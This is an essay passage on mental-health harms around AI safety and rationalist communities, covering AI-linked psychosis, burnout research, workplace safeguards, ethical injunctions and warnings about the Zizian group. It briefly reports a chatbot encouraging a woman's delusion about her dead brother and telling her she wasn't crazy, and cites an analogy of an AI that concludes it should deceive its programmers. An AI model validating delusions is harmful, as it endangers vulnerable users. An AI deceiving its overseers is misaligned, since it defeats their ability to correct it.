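Delusions reflected current ideas long before AI. James Tilly Matthews, a London tea merchant whose case a doctor described in 1810, believed that a gang was controlling minds with an "Air Loom", a machine powered by gases and magnetism. The study of both was new at the time, but hardly anyone would blame it for his illness. Similarly, Jessica Taylor's fear that she had destroyed parts of the world is weak evidence that MIRI's ideas made her ill. If she had worked at a bank, she might have become just as ill and feared that she had ruined the economy.

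The theme can still affect what happens next, as when Taylor's fear of hurting people kept her lying still. Friends who also worry about AI may take longer to notice that something is wrong.

Clinicians can't tell a delusion from an extreme belief just by how absurd it is. Scott Alexander's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* (2025) explains that psychiatrists don't call a belief a delusion if it is widespread in the patient's culture. A man who thinks demons are attacking him is delusional, unless he comes from a community where many people have that experience. Alexander thinks this exception is partly self-protection, since no psychiatrist wants to commit someone for practicing a religion. But he also thinks it has a real basis, because most people judge ideas by what their friends accept, so a healthy person can come to believe something very strange.

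The forensic psychiatrist Tahir Rahman and his colleagues call such ideas "extreme overvalued beliefs" and think the Norwegian mass killer Anders Breivik had them. The holder shares the belief with others, defends it passionately and becomes more rigid over time, but is not psychotic. Besides asking how the person came to the idea, a clinician can look for signs of illness such as hallucinations, disorganized speech and a stream of new delusions that nobody suggested.

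An in-between case is *folie à deux*, in which a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who lives with them and sees few other people. Separating the two usually cures the second person. Alexander would expect that person to have few other symptoms, because they picked up the delusion the way people pick up ordinary mistakes. Much of the talk of demons at Leverage may have spread like this, which would help explain why Laurenson found so little evidence of psychotic breaks there. If so, counting cases of psychosis would miss people who were terrified by a belief their colleagues shared.

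### Chatbots that agree

Psychiatrists face the same problem with chatbots. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself, and that she could reach him through a chatbot. The chatbot encouraged her and told her she wasn't crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotics, but relapsed three months later, after stopping them, restarting the stimulants and continuing to use chatbots heavily. Because so many things changed at once, even doctors who could read the chat logs can't say how much the chatbot contributed.

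To estimate how common AI-linked psychosis is, Alexander asked 4,156 readers, who didn't know the topic in advance, whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of it. They reported 77 cases. Assuming that each reader was answering for about 150 people, he estimated one case per 10,000 people a year. To check this method, he also asked readers how many people close to them were named Michael or had an identical twin, and got close to the true rates.

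Some of these cases involved beliefs about AI, such as that a chatbot had "awoken", and others had nothing to do with AI or saving the world. He sorted the 60 relevant cases that readers had described clearly. In 19 the person already had a psychotic illness, in another 19 the person had some other risk factor, such as drug use, and in 16 the person had become eccentric but not psychotic. Only six people had become fully psychotic with no known risk factor, and the true number may be lower, since friends often don't know someone's medical history. If psychosis among rationalists has a similar pattern, most of the people affected were already at risk, though the ideas may have made some of them worse.

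### Which explanation fits which harm

Fear of Roko's basilisk depends most clearly on a belief, since nobody can dread that AI without having heard of it. But people with anxiety disorders or OCD were much more likely to feel the fear, so it seems to come from both the belief and the vulnerability.

The same is probably true of limitless guilt, though vulnerability probably plays a larger part. Holly Elmore was tormented about eating meat as a small child, long before she met an effective altruist. The recoveries give conflicting evidence. Tyler Alterman improved after changing his ethics, but the animal activist improved while still believing that Singer is right.

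Long hours, insecure jobs and difficult colleagues are enough to explain burnout. The ordinary rate of psychosis could also account for many of the scattered cases, though not easily for a tight cluster.

In the high-demand groups, conditions seem to have mattered most, judging by how differently Leverage's teams fared. The belief explanation for the killings is strongest in the case of the 2022 attack on Lind. But only one group was involved in the killings, so nobody can separate the effect of LaSota's rule about never yielding from the effects of fear and isolation. If Daniel Moreno-Gama carried out the attack on Sam Altman's home, it may have required both a belief and an illness.

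### A study that could tell them apart

Researchers would need to start before anyone was harmed. They could ask people who had just joined a forum or applied for a fellowship about their past diagnoses, beliefs and living arrangements, then follow them for several years, including those who left. New medical students or climate activists could serve as a comparison group. Problems that predated the first contact would suggest that these communities attract people who are already vulnerable. If people who had been well developed problems that grew with the strength of their belief, that would suggest the beliefs cause harm. Problems found only in those who moved in with their colleagues would suggest that group conditions are the cause.

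An easier approach is to compare people who were narrowly accepted to competitive training programs such as MATS with people who were narrowly rejected. The two groups should have similar beliefs and histories, so a later difference in their health would probably come from the program or the rejection.

Psychosis is too rare for most such studies to detect an effect. If the beliefs doubled the risk, researchers who followed 5,000 believers and 5,000 similar people for ten years would expect about 27 cases among the believers and 13 among the others, but random variation would hide the difference about half the time. Scrupulosity, anxiety and burnout are common enough to study with a few hundred people.

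Starting with existing surveys would cost less. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* reports that 17% of ACX readers were extremely worried about existential risk from AI and 13% were not worried at all, or about 1,000 and 800 people if everyone answered. Researchers could ask both groups in a future survey whether they had a diagnosis before they first heard the argument.

It would be unethical to randomly assign people to be frightened, but researchers could randomly assign treatments. Half of a group of guilt-ridden altruists could get standard therapy for scrupulosity, which doesn't challenge their ethical beliefs, and the other half could work through the philosophical case against limitless obligation. If believing in limitless obligation keeps the guilt going, the philosophy should help at least as much as the therapy.

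## Safeguards inside research organizations

A research institute can introduce safeguards before anyone settles whether thinking about astronomical stakes makes people ill. It decides how long staff work, who may ask about their private lives, whom they may talk to, and what happens when they complain or quit. It can't choose what they believe about the far future.

### Hours, leave and contracts

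The best-known trials of ways to reduce burnout involve doctors. *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Panagioti, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2017) pooled 20 comparisons covering 1,550 physicians, nearly all from randomized trials. Measures aimed at the individual, such as mindfulness courses, reduced emotional exhaustion by 0.18 standard deviations, while changes to the job, such as lighter workloads or new schedules, reduced it by 0.45. After a job change, the average doctor was less exhausted than about 67% of the comparison group. The figure was about 57% for individual measures, and it would be 50% if a measure had no effect.

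Only eight of the comparisons tested changes to the job, and later reviewers have disagreed about them. *Individual and organizational interventions to reduce burnout in resident physicians* (Kiratipaisarl, Surawattanasakul and Sirikul, 2024) reviewed 33 studies of doctors in specialist training. Individual measures reduced exhaustion by 0.25 standard deviations, while the eight organizational studies showed no clear benefit. This weakens the case for organizational changes for young researchers on fellowships, who have more in common with trainee doctors than with senior ones. However, most of those eight studies changed the length of shifts or added a rest day, which may leave people with the same amount of work and less time to do it.

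*Organizational interventions and occupational burnout* (Bes, Shoman and colleagues, 2023) found an average reduction in burnout of 0.30 across 13 studies, 12 of them in healthcare. The reduction was 0.44 where employers cut the workload and 0.54 where they combined changes to the job with help for individuals. Each of the larger figures comes from only two studies, and Bes and colleagues rated the evidence as very low quality. In one workload study, four clinics increased their staff by half, which few institutes could afford.

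An intervention can also be called "organizational" without changing anyone's job. *Effectiveness of Organizational Interventions to Reduce Burnout in the Workplace* (Araújo, Bártolo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, but many of the programs were mindfulness or coping classes held at work. Most of the benefits were short-lived.

There is less evidence from offices, but it is more relevant. *Does a Flexibility/Support Organizational Initiative Improve High-Tech Employees’ Well-Being?* (Moen et al., 2016) describes a randomized trial in the IT division of a large company, where some groups of staff got more control over when and where they worked. The review *The Effect of Employee-Oriented Flexible Work on Mental Health* reports that burnout fell significantly across the sample of 865 people. Giving researchers the same freedom would cost an institute very little.

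Studies of shorter weeks have found larger changes, but the studies are weaker. In *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers’ Well-Being*, Fan, Schor and colleagues studied 2,896 employees at 141 organizations that tried a four-day week at full pay for six months. Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?* reports that burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a five-point scale, but barely changed among 285 employees at other organizations. The participating organizations had volunteered and had reorganized their work beforehand, so the shorter week may not explain all of the improvement. *Beyond the Hype*, which covers earlier research, calls the peer-reviewed trials inconclusive. The only clear success was a trial in which 28 Swedish social workers cut their hours by a quarter.

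These studies justify limits on workload, but they don't justify expecting large benefits. An institute might cap the week at 45 hours, averaged over a month, and allow more only for a named deadline with time off afterward. Somebody also has to remove projects, or people will just do the extra work on Sundays. When someone is on leave, a colleague should take over their messages so that nobody needs to contact them.

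Longer contracts address another source of stress, constantly having to look for the next job. The burnout trials described here did not test them, so the evidence for them comes from how people in the field describe their lives. Longer contracts reduce an institute's flexibility more than they raise its spending. With one researcher's salary for two years, an institute could instead try out four people for six months each and learn more about whom to keep. A reasonable compromise is a short first contract followed by a long one, with a decision at least three months before the first one ends.

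### Work, home and therapy

Brennan advises readers to keep work, housing and therapy separate. An employee whose boss is also her landlord and therapist risks losing her salary, her home and her therapy if she refuses a request from him. At Leverage, colleagues often filled several of these roles for one another.

No one has run a trial of this separation, and it would be hard to do so ethically. The evidence is a handful of cases, and not all of them support separation. The residents of Benton House shared a home and a mission, and mostly did well. Sharing a house with colleagues is probably harmless for many people, but it becomes dangerous when a manager can take away their housing.

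If an institute must help with housing, it can have staff sign leases directly with a landlord. Failing that, it can promise in writing that anyone who leaves the job may stay in the housing for three months. Managers shouldn't live with people they manage. If two people in a reporting line start a romantic relationship, one should stop reporting to the other, and the more senior person should have to disclose the relationship.

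Therapy needs a stricter rule because what a person reveals in it can't be taken back. Staff should choose their own therapist or coach outside the organization, and the employer should pay through an allowance that doesn't require a diagnosis or a therapist's notes. A supervisor may ask what is delaying a draft and what would help, but may not ask about childhood beliefs that might explain the delay, even with good intentions.

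Coaching from someone with training can help. In one of the trials that Araújo and colleagues reviewed, professionally trained peers coached doctors, whose burnout scores fell by 21.6% while those in the comparison group rose by 2.5%. An untrained director who decides whether to renew a researcher's contract can't offer the same help, because the researcher has a good reason to hide whatever is most wrong.

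Effective altruist organizations have particular difficulty with safeguards because colleagues are often friends. *Power dynamics between people in EA* (Wise, 2022) describes the movement as both a social community and a professional field. Wise thinks organizations should have policies for obvious differences in power, such as between a manager and the people she manages, but that formal rules would be too heavy-handed for the many smaller ones. That seems right, since people can easily follow a rule against managing a housemate, but banning friendships at work would isolate them further.

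### What staff may always say

A laboratory may have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting a dangerous technical result, a security weakness or a donor's identity. But secrecy can also cut a frightened employee off from help, as Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI suggests.

A confidentiality agreement can include a short list of people to whom staff may always speak: a doctor, a therapist, a lawyer, and one outside adviser who has agreed to keep technical matters private. The agreement should also say that working conditions, a manager's behavior, and the employee's own health are never confidential. Staff should get the list on their first day, because someone having a breakdown is unlikely to read a contract carefully.

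Letting researchers talk to a clinician about their work raises the risk of a leak only slightly, because a clinician rarely needs the technical details. A researcher can say "I can't sleep because I think my work will cause a disaster," which is enough to begin treatment and doesn't reveal how the disaster would happen. A researcher who fears acausal extortion can likewise say that she is afraid an AI will punish her, without explaining the theory.

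People also need a way to get help without their employer finding out. An organization can give them a list of independent support services, which takes an afternoon to compile. In a Ugandan study of child abuse, all the interviewers received contact details for such services and could use them without the study team knowing.

### Complaints and boards

A complaint about a director is useless if it goes to the director. It may be little better if it goes to the director's closest friend, or if an associate of the organization investigates, as happened at Leverage. Several people can each know about one incident for a long time before anyone knows about all of them, and an outside channel shortens that time.

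*Resource on whistleblowing and other ways of escalating concerns* (Wise, 2023) lists problems that staff may need to raise, from missing policies and unfair treatment to disagreements about strategy. These shouldn't all go through the same channel. Staff can argue about the research agenda at a meeting, but an employee whose manager is pressing her for sex needs someone outside the organization to turn to.

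A small organization could name two people to accept complaints, at least one of whom has no job, home or close friendship connected to it. They should reply within a few days, tell the accused person what the allegation is, and let them answer it. For a year after a complaint, the organization should need the board's approval to dismiss the complainant, cut her pay or let her contract lapse. This protection could also make it slower to remove someone who is bad at the job.

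The board also has to be able to remove the leader. A board of the founder and two friends formally has that power but will almost never use it. People with board experience often advise small, narrow boards to add members with a wider range of skills. Outsiders should hold the majority, and they should meet staff without the director present at least twice a year.

Even an independent board may need more than legal power to remove a leader. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. Before dismissing a leader, a board therefore needs to know who would take over and how it would explain the decision to staff and funders.

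Effective altruist organizations have made some of these changes. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) describes reforms at a charity that housed several of the movement's main projects. After the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, the charity changed its boards, streamlined its whistleblowing policies and updated its harassment policy. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Project on organizational reforms in EA* included advice to two large organizations on the makeup of their boards, and advice gathered from staff and board members at places where leadership had gone seriously wrong.

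An outsider can't tell from these lists of actions whether a junior employee now finds it easier to report her boss. The argument for complaint channels is based on what happened in places that had none people trusted. One easy test is to ask staff anonymously each year whether they know whom to contact and would expect to keep their jobs if they complained.

### Leaving without a penalty

Elizabeth Van Nostrand points out that people in troubled groups fare better when they feel secure enough to push back or leave. The same is true in ordinary jobs, so good terms for leaving also protect the people who stay.

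The main measures are notice pay, a factual reference that doesn't depend on the director's goodwill, and no requirement to stay silent about how the organization treats people. Penalties for refusing to agree to silence can be large. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned if they didn't sign a promise never to criticize the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologized, and OpenAI dropped the terms.

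Leaving can also carry informal penalties. If colleagues treat a resignation as abandoning the world, a person may stay for years in a job that is harming them. A director can counter this by speaking well of people who leave, inviting them back to visit, and telling new staff that most people will eventually leave to do something else.

### Research on extreme suffering and acausal threats

Some researchers study s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Others study conflict and extortion between future AI systems. Even if they have a kind manager and a 40-hour week, the job itself involves imagining the worst things that could happen.

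Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* describes the organization's goal as addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI, and its main ethical focus as reducing involuntary suffering. Its website has a link for anonymous feedback, which could alert managers to a problem, though it is hard to help someone who can't be identified. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst* advertises a six-week program on s-risks that aims to provide a "supportive environment" for a disturbing subject. Skeptics are also welcome, including people who may conclude that nobody can influence such distant events. This is a useful safeguard because participants who may reject the premise are free to leave the subject.

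No one has published a trial on the mental health of s-risk researchers, so the nearest evidence comes from people who handle disturbing material in other jobs. Content moderators decide whether images and videos of violence or abuse break a platform's rules, often in 10 to 30 seconds each and sometimes thousands of times in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. Red-teamers, who try to make AI systems produce harmful output so that developers can prevent it, are a closer comparison. *When Testing AI Tests Us* points out that moderators review such material while red-teamers have to invent ways to create it. People who study worst-case futures must also use their imagination, though they spend more time on abstract models than on photographs.

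After a hard week, many managers would first think of gathering everyone to talk about how it affected them. Psychological debriefing, a formal version of this, began with emergency crews in the 1980s. Two facilitators usually lead the group through seven stages in a single session of one to three hours, ideally within three days of a traumatic event. Members describe what happened and how they reacted, and the facilitators explain that such reactions are normal.

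The results have been disappointing. *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* describes an earlier review of 11 trials with many kinds of trauma survivors. Six found no difference and two found harm, which was more likely to appear in the trials with the longest follow-up. One possible reason is that most people recover by themselves, and *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* suggests that making them revisit the event may interrupt that recovery.

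Defenders of debriefing dispute the evidence of harm. Stileman and Jones (2023), in *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, explain that in the two trials with the worst results, which involved burns and road accidents, the debriefed patients were more badly injured to begin with. Adjusting for this removed most of the harm. The sessions were also often too short, and the patients were individual members of the public, although the method was designed for teams who work together.

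Stileman and Jones reviewed 17 controlled studies of debriefing after trauma at work. People who were debriefed had slightly fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress, by 0.11 standard deviations, but chance could easily explain the difference. In the randomized trials the difference was only 0.05. Studies of single sessions showed a small benefit of 0.19, but there were signs that small studies with null results had gone unpublished. Debriefing probably doesn't help or harm most work teams much. This evidence is too weak to justify making anyone attend, and Britain's official guidelines advise against offering debriefing at all.

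The trial most relevant to researchers took place in Uganda. In *Secondary distress in violence researchers*, Grundlingh, Knight and colleagues (2017) studied 53 people who spent five weeks interviewing thousands of children about violence and abuse. Half attended three group debriefings, and the other half watched light-hearted films at the same times. Average distress changed by the same small amount in both groups. The film group did better on symptoms of trauma, by Stileman and Jones's calculation. With so few participants, that difference may not mean much, but the trial showed no benefit of debriefing over watching films.

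People who felt that the study's managers supported them had far lower odds of distress at the end. This could be partly because unhappy people notice less support, but the finding fits the research on aid workers. Distress at the start also strongly predicted distress at the end. Employers can respond by describing the work plainly in the job advertisement and letting people decide. They shouldn't screen applicants' mental health, because that would teach applicants to lie.

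An institute in this area could make work on the most disturbing topics voluntary, limit it to part of each week, and let anyone switch projects without giving a reason. Researchers writing internal papers can replace graphic descriptions with a one-sentence summary when that is enough. Nobody should have to read about acausal extortion to keep a job on another subject. If a researcher becomes frightened by it, a colleague can answer her once, calmly, and then suggest a clinician who treats obsessive fears. Assigning her to find the flaw in the argument would give her a professional reason to keep checking it.

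### A ten-person institute

Suppose ten people work at an AI safety institute, and most of them live in a house it rents. The director assigns the rooms, renews contracts every six months, and coaches each researcher for an hour a week on whatever is holding them back. The board consists of the director and two old friends. Everyone works about 60 hours a week, and nobody has complained.

In a coaching session, one researcher admits to the director that she has been having panic attacks and has started to doubt the project. He is sympathetic. A month later he must decide whether to renew her contract, and he can't forget what she told him. If he lets her go, she will lose her income, her room and her only counselor in the same week. Even if he keeps her, she will probably be more careful about what she says to him.

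A sensible order of changes would be:

1. The director stops coaching at once, promises not to use or repeat what he has heard, and offers everyone an allowance for outside help.
2. The same week, he promises in writing that anyone who leaves can keep their room for three months.
3. Within a month, an outsider starts to accept complaints. One of the director's friends leaves the board and three independent members join, which gives them a majority of three to two.
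4. Within six months, the residents take over the lease and the director moves out.
5. At the next renewal, staff get longer contracts with a limit on hours, and the institute drops some projects to make that possible.

The limit on hours comes last, although it has the most support from trials, because exhaustion improved only modestly in those trials. Mixing work, housing and therapy seems to have contributed to much worse harm at Leverage. Stopping the coaching also costs nothing, and every further session would give the director more power over someone. The promise about rooms comes before the complaints channel because people who might lose their home won't use the channel.

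An organization of ten people who each earn $100,000 has a payroll of $1 million. Twenty outside sessions per person at $200 each would cost $40,000 a year. If two people leave each year with three months' pay, that adds $50,000, and a retainer for the person who handles complaints might be $5,000. The total is $95,000, or almost a tenth of payroll. The actual cost would be lower, since not everyone would use every session.

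### Money and urgency

Some small organizations can't spare one researcher in ten, but the most urgent changes on the list cost almost nothing, and several institutes can share a complaints officer or a list of therapists. The EA Forum post *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* gives one person's rough guess that a whole set of new services for the field would cost about $300,000, which would be a small sum if dozens of employers split it. Shorter hours aren't only for rich companies either. The management researcher Paula O'Kane told the Science Media Centre that many of the organizations in the four-day-week trial were nonprofits.

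A three-person project is too small to have an independent board and an HR department, but it can avoid making one founder everyone's landlord and therapist, and it can ask someone at another organization to take complaints.

The objection from urgency is harder to answer, but it applies only to the cap on working hours. If AI may decide humanity's fate within a few years, a cap could seem to give up time needed to prevent a disaster. But researchers don't finish papers sooner because their director owns their housing, and preventing them from telling outsiders that a plan looks wrong makes the work less likely to succeed.

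Shorter hours did not cause the collapse in productivity that people had feared in the British four-day-week pilot, according to Fortune (2023). Staff spent less time on things that had never been productive. Fan told Scientific American that the researchers also had not found increased stress from squeezing the same work into four days, which Fan had wondered about. In a randomized trial described in *Workplace Mental Health Programs for Healthcare Workers*, staff with less time pressure were less burned out and less likely to want to leave, which matters to an institute that needs years to train a good researcher.

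None of these studies involved people racing to finish AI safety research, and an institute that already wastes little time may get less done in a shorter week. Its staff may sometimes have good reason to work very long hours for a month before an important deadline. They should know when the long hours will end, and any of them should be able to decline the extra work without losing their job.

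## Safeguards in the wider community

Most people who read LessWrong or go to effective altruist meetups don't work for any organization in the movement, so they have no contract limiting their hours and no board to hear their complaints. If one of them stops sleeping and starts talking about demons, friends, housemates, forum moderators and party organizers are the most likely to notice. Few of them have any training for this, and none can order the person to do anything.

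Brennan ended the article on troubled groups with advice for these people. Some of it also applies to employers, such as keeping housing and therapy separate from work. The rest concerns friendships, careers and which arguments to trust. All the advice comes from about ten interviews, so it helps to compare it with larger studies.

### Friends outside the group

Brennan suggests belonging to several social circles, having some friends who aren't rationalists, and being wary of a demanding group if you have nowhere else to go. One interviewee judged whether a project was a cult by whether people regularly left the house.

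In the 1980s, the sociologist Stuart Wright compared 45 people who had left three demanding religious movements with 45 who had stayed. Leaving often began when something broke the group's insulation from the outside world, such as a long spell away, or when two members grew closer to each other than to the group. This fits Brennan's advice, as does a 2013 study of older people in England by Tegan Cruwys and colleagues. Depressed people who had belonged to no clubs or groups were 24% less likely to relapse if they joined one, and 63% less likely if they joined three. People who are recovering may find it easier to join groups, so some of that difference probably isn't due to the groups.

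Brennan advises friends of someone already in a closed group to stay in touch, have normal conversations and not make her defend the group. A friend can still say once that the group worries him, then talk about something else. Wright and a colleague, Elizabeth Piper, found that people who left were more likely to have close families, and also more likely to have parents who disapproved of the group.

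This advice suits groups that make their members miserable better than groups whose members may be violent. After the killings in January 2025, LessWrong users discussed how to respond in *Thread for Sense-Making on Recent Murders and How to Sanely Respond*. One had urged people to keep talking to those around LaSota. Another answered that if people in a nearby social scene start dying, it is wise to leave that scene alone. A friend of someone in such a group can still answer emails without visiting.

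Leaving a group also takes money, which funders could provide. A $6,000 grant might cover a deposit and a few months' rent somewhere cheap, and twenty grants a year would cost $120,000. The fund shouldn't require applicants to denounce the group, because some will still have friends in it.

### Honest expectations about careers

Brennan wants the community to tell newcomers how likely they are to get a job in AI safety, and to stop treating life without one as pointless. The article describes people who are desperate to help and can't find a way. Some are repeatedly rejected or move from one small grant to another, and those who fare worse join a group that will accept them.

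The odds of admission are poor, even for someone who applies to several training programs. With five programs that each accept 5% of applicants, an average applicant to all five would have about a 23% chance of getting into at least one if the decisions were independent. Her real chance is lower because the programs look for similar people.

Research on honest recruitment offers mild support. James Earnest, David Allen and Ronald Landis (2011) pooled 52 studies of "realistic job previews", in which employers tell applicants about a job's drawbacks. New hires who got a preview were slightly less likely to quit, apparently because they thought the employer was honest. Those studies followed new hires, while Brennan is mostly worried about rejected applicants. Still, a program could easily publish its acceptance rate and say what happened to last year's unsuccessful applicants.

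One of Brennan's interviewees thought that early rationalists had helped struggling newcomers, then "pulled the ladder up behind them" once they had their own lives in order. Brennan isn't sure this is true, and thinks the community supports many vulnerable people and fails many others.

### Arguments that end in hurting someone

Brennan also advises trusting a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting people is fine or that nothing else matters. Part of the reason is that the chance of error grows with each step. If an argument needs ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the whole argument has a 35% chance of being right. Someone who checks each step and feels fairly sure of it can easily feel fairly sure of the conclusion too.

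Checking an argument with friends helps only if they didn't all learn it from the same person, so Brennan suggests asking someone who wasn't introduced by anyone in the group. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, told Brennan that rationalists who distrust experts often do hand over their thinking to others, "but not to the typical authorities".

For the worst conclusions, Brennan recommends a stronger safeguard that Yudkowsky proposed in *Ethical Injunctions*. An ethical injunction is a rule against doing something even when it seems right. Alignment Forum's *ethical injunction* gives robbing banks for a good cause as an example of a forbidden act. Yudkowsky's example is murdering an innocent person who has helped you.

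The rule rests partly on his argument, described earlier, that someone who finds a good case for killing has probably reasoned badly. He adds that some kinds of action, such as self-deception, occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person hadn't considered.

Suppose that among a million people, one is really in a situation where killing an innocent person would do more good than harm, and 100 others have wrongly convinced themselves that they are. All 101 have an argument that seems sound to them. Any of them who knew these figures should put their own chance of being right at about 1%.

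Yudkowsky argues against trying to correct for this by redoing the calculation. He compares someone who does so to an unfinished AI that has concluded it should deceive its programmers. The programmers would want it to shut down at once, without reconsidering, because whatever corrupted its goals would probably corrupt the second calculation too. If 100 people were mistaken for every one who was right, and rechecking changed the minds of 90 of the mistaken people, ten would still be mistaken for every one who was right. He adds that people who think they have outgrown their ethics nearly always argue for more permission. He advises people to decide whether they are smarter than their ethics before they are tempted.

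A standard objection among philosophers is that if only consequences make an act right, a rule against killing has no authority of its own. In 1956, J. J. C. Smart used the term "rule worship" for obeying a rule when breaking it would do more good. R. M. Hare replied in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that a theory of what makes acts right needn't be the method people use to decide. He argued that an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias could judge each case by its results, but human beings get better results by training themselves to follow good rules and examining those rules when they are calm.

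A rule can also create the situations in which breaking it looks attractive. In an example from LessWrong's *ethical injunction*, a person planning a murder confesses to a priest only because he expects the priest to keep quiet. A priest known to make exceptions for murder would hear no such confessions, so he could not use them to prevent murders.

Hare's reply doesn't fully answer Smart, because the one person in the million who is right still does the wrong thing by obeying the rule. Yudkowsky accepts something like this. He isn't sure he can endorse rules that bind in every state of mind, and he can't bring himself to condemn the Norwegian saboteurs who sank a ferry in 1944 to keep heavy water from Germany's nuclear program. Eighteen people died, and the saboteurs hadn't warned a watchman who had helped them. But they had asked London for approval, so the decision didn't depend on one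 person's private reasoning.

The word "innocent" also leaves a loophole. By one account of LaSota's theory, about 95% of people are "nongood" at their core and can't change. Someone who believed that could promise never to harm the innocent and believe the promise protected hardly anyone. A safer rule forbids attacking anybody, regardless of guilt, except to stop a physical attack already under way. This would also exclude the argument that firebombing an AI executive is self-defense.

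### Who warned about the Zizians

Rationalists were uneasy about LaSota years before anyone died. The Wall Street Journal's *A Silicon Valley Intellectual Society Kicked Them Out* reports that one organization expelled her from its official events. The Nation (2025) reports that she and a close friend had begun to attend community events only occasionally, as they talked online with people who shared their views.

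Public warnings increased after police arrested LaSota and three others at the protest in November 2019. *The post-rationalist murder spree's so-called "cult" leader has finally been arrested. What?* recounts that people in the community began posting that she was dangerous and resembled a cult leader, and began calling her followers "Zizians". The most detailed warning was *The Zizians*, by the pseudonymous writer Mojave, which is undated but describes no event later than the protest. Mojave counted at least nine people who supported LaSota's ideas, told AI researchers not to join them, and wrote that LaSota urged recruits to leave friends and partners.

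Mojave also warned that never surrendering to a stronger opponent was "a sure way to see the inside of a jail cell", or to die.

These warnings may have kept some people away, though nobody can count how many. They were meant for potential recruits, and nothing public suggests that anyone sent one to Curtis Lind, who let members of the group live on his land. Even a personal warning could fail. Newsweek's *Who Are the Zizians?* quotes Taylor as saying that she had told Ophelia Bauckholt that the group was a "death cult with a high local death rate". The two last spoke in 2023, and Bauckholt died in the Vermont shootout in 2025.

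The rift also removed people who might have noticed the group changing. Anna Salamon, the head of CFAR, said that the followers who left with LaSota were "extremely vulnerable and isolated", according to WHYY's *A Vermont border agent’s death was the latest violence*. Several people told Brennan that the main sign someone had joined was that they vanished from the internet for months. A friend could have recognized that sign more easily than a moderator, who might have been relieved that a difficult user had gone quiet.

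People had limited options in 2019, because the protesters were frightening but unarmed, and holding alarming beliefs is legal. CFAR could reasonably keep LaSota out of its events, and it has since tightened security and raised its standards of behavior. The police had far more to act on after the attack on Lind in November 2022.

### How professionals assess threats

Threat assessors try to determine whether a particular person is moving toward violence and, if so, to intervene. Their methods draw heavily on a 1999 study for the US Secret Service, in which Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil examined 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans or come close to doing so. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police, but many had told somebody else about their intentions.

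Assessors therefore pay more attention to what a person is doing than to how menacing he sounds. They ask whether he has fixed on a particular target, looked for a weapon, become violent for the first time, or started saying he has no other choice. Friends often see such changes first. In a 2018 FBI study by James Silver, Andre Simons and Sarah Craun of 63 people who carried out or attempted mass shootings, 56% had revealed their intentions to a third party, but someone had told the police about worrying behavior in only 41% of cases.

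These studies covered only attackers, so they can't show how many people say similar things and never hurt anyone. As with the checklist for apocalyptic groups, nearly everyone a forum flagged would be harmless. Assessors deal with this mainly by starting with mild responses.

Dewey Cornell and colleagues (2012) tested that approach in 40 Virginia schools, training staff at about half of them, chosen at random, to distinguish passing outbursts from serious threats. Among 201 students who had made threats, those at the trained schools had about four times the odds of getting counseling and about a third of the odds of a long suspension. The trial was far too small to show whether this prevents violence. It did reduce the harm of false alarms to students, which matters because losing friends and a home over a false alarm gives a person a new grievance.

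Some people who alarm the authorities mainly need a doctor. At Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, police officers and psychiatric nurses work together on cases of people who become obsessed with politicians or royalty. Of the 100 people in an early study of its cases, 86 were psychotic and 57 went into hospital.

When someone has a weapon and a target, or says he is about to hurt someone, the police and the intended victim need to know. Stop AI did roughly this in 2025, when it told the police and AI companies about a member it had expelled. Someone who hears voices or hasn't slept for days, but shows no sign of hurting anyone, needs medical help. In the United States, friends can call the crisis line 988, and some cities send mental health workers without police. These options are worth trying before calling the police, because police calls about people in crisis sometimes end in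 a shooting.

Friends shouldn't wait to see whether psychosis passes. John Kane and colleagues (2016) ran an American trial with 404 people in their first episode, half of whom had been ill for more than 74 weeks before they got proper treatment. A program combining medication, therapy, family education and help with work or school helped people more if they had started treatment sooner.

### Warning people in public

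A useful warning describes what somebody did and how the writer knows. Readers can judge the danger from a statement like "He hit a colleague on Tuesday", and the accused can dispute it. "He runs a death cult" is harder to check and more likely to frighten people who have done nothing wrong. Truth is a defense against a defamation claim, but proving it in court can cost more than most forum users have.

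People disagree about how long to give the accused to respond before publishing complaints. In September 2023, Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, published complaints by former workers at Nonlinear, a small organization that supported AI safety projects. Nonlinear had threatened to sue for libel and had asked for another week to gather its evidence, but Pace didn't wait. Three months later, Nonlinear published a very long reply that disputed most of the claims, but many readers had already made up their minds. A week's delay seems reasonable when nobody is in immediate danger.

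One participant in the LessWrong thread said "Zizian" can mean either someone who has read LaSota's blog and broadly agrees with it or a member of an alleged criminal conspiracy. People who issue warnings without separating these meanings accuse blog readers of murder and give them a reason to trust only one another.

Several people in the group are transgender, and Mojave's warning described transgender people as an excellent fit for indoctrination. Human Events' *ANDY NGO to POSOBIEC* (2026) went much further, promoting a book with "Trans Death Cult" in its title. Users in the LessWrong thread put the transgender share of survey respondents between 5% and 10.5%, depending on the year and on whether they counted non-binary people. Even at 5%, a community of 5,000 would have 250 transgender members. If ten of them had joined the group, 96% would have had nothing to do with it. Suspicion of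 the rest would drive away people who may already have lost their families and who most need friends elsewhere. Suspicion of people with a psychiatric diagnosis would do the same.

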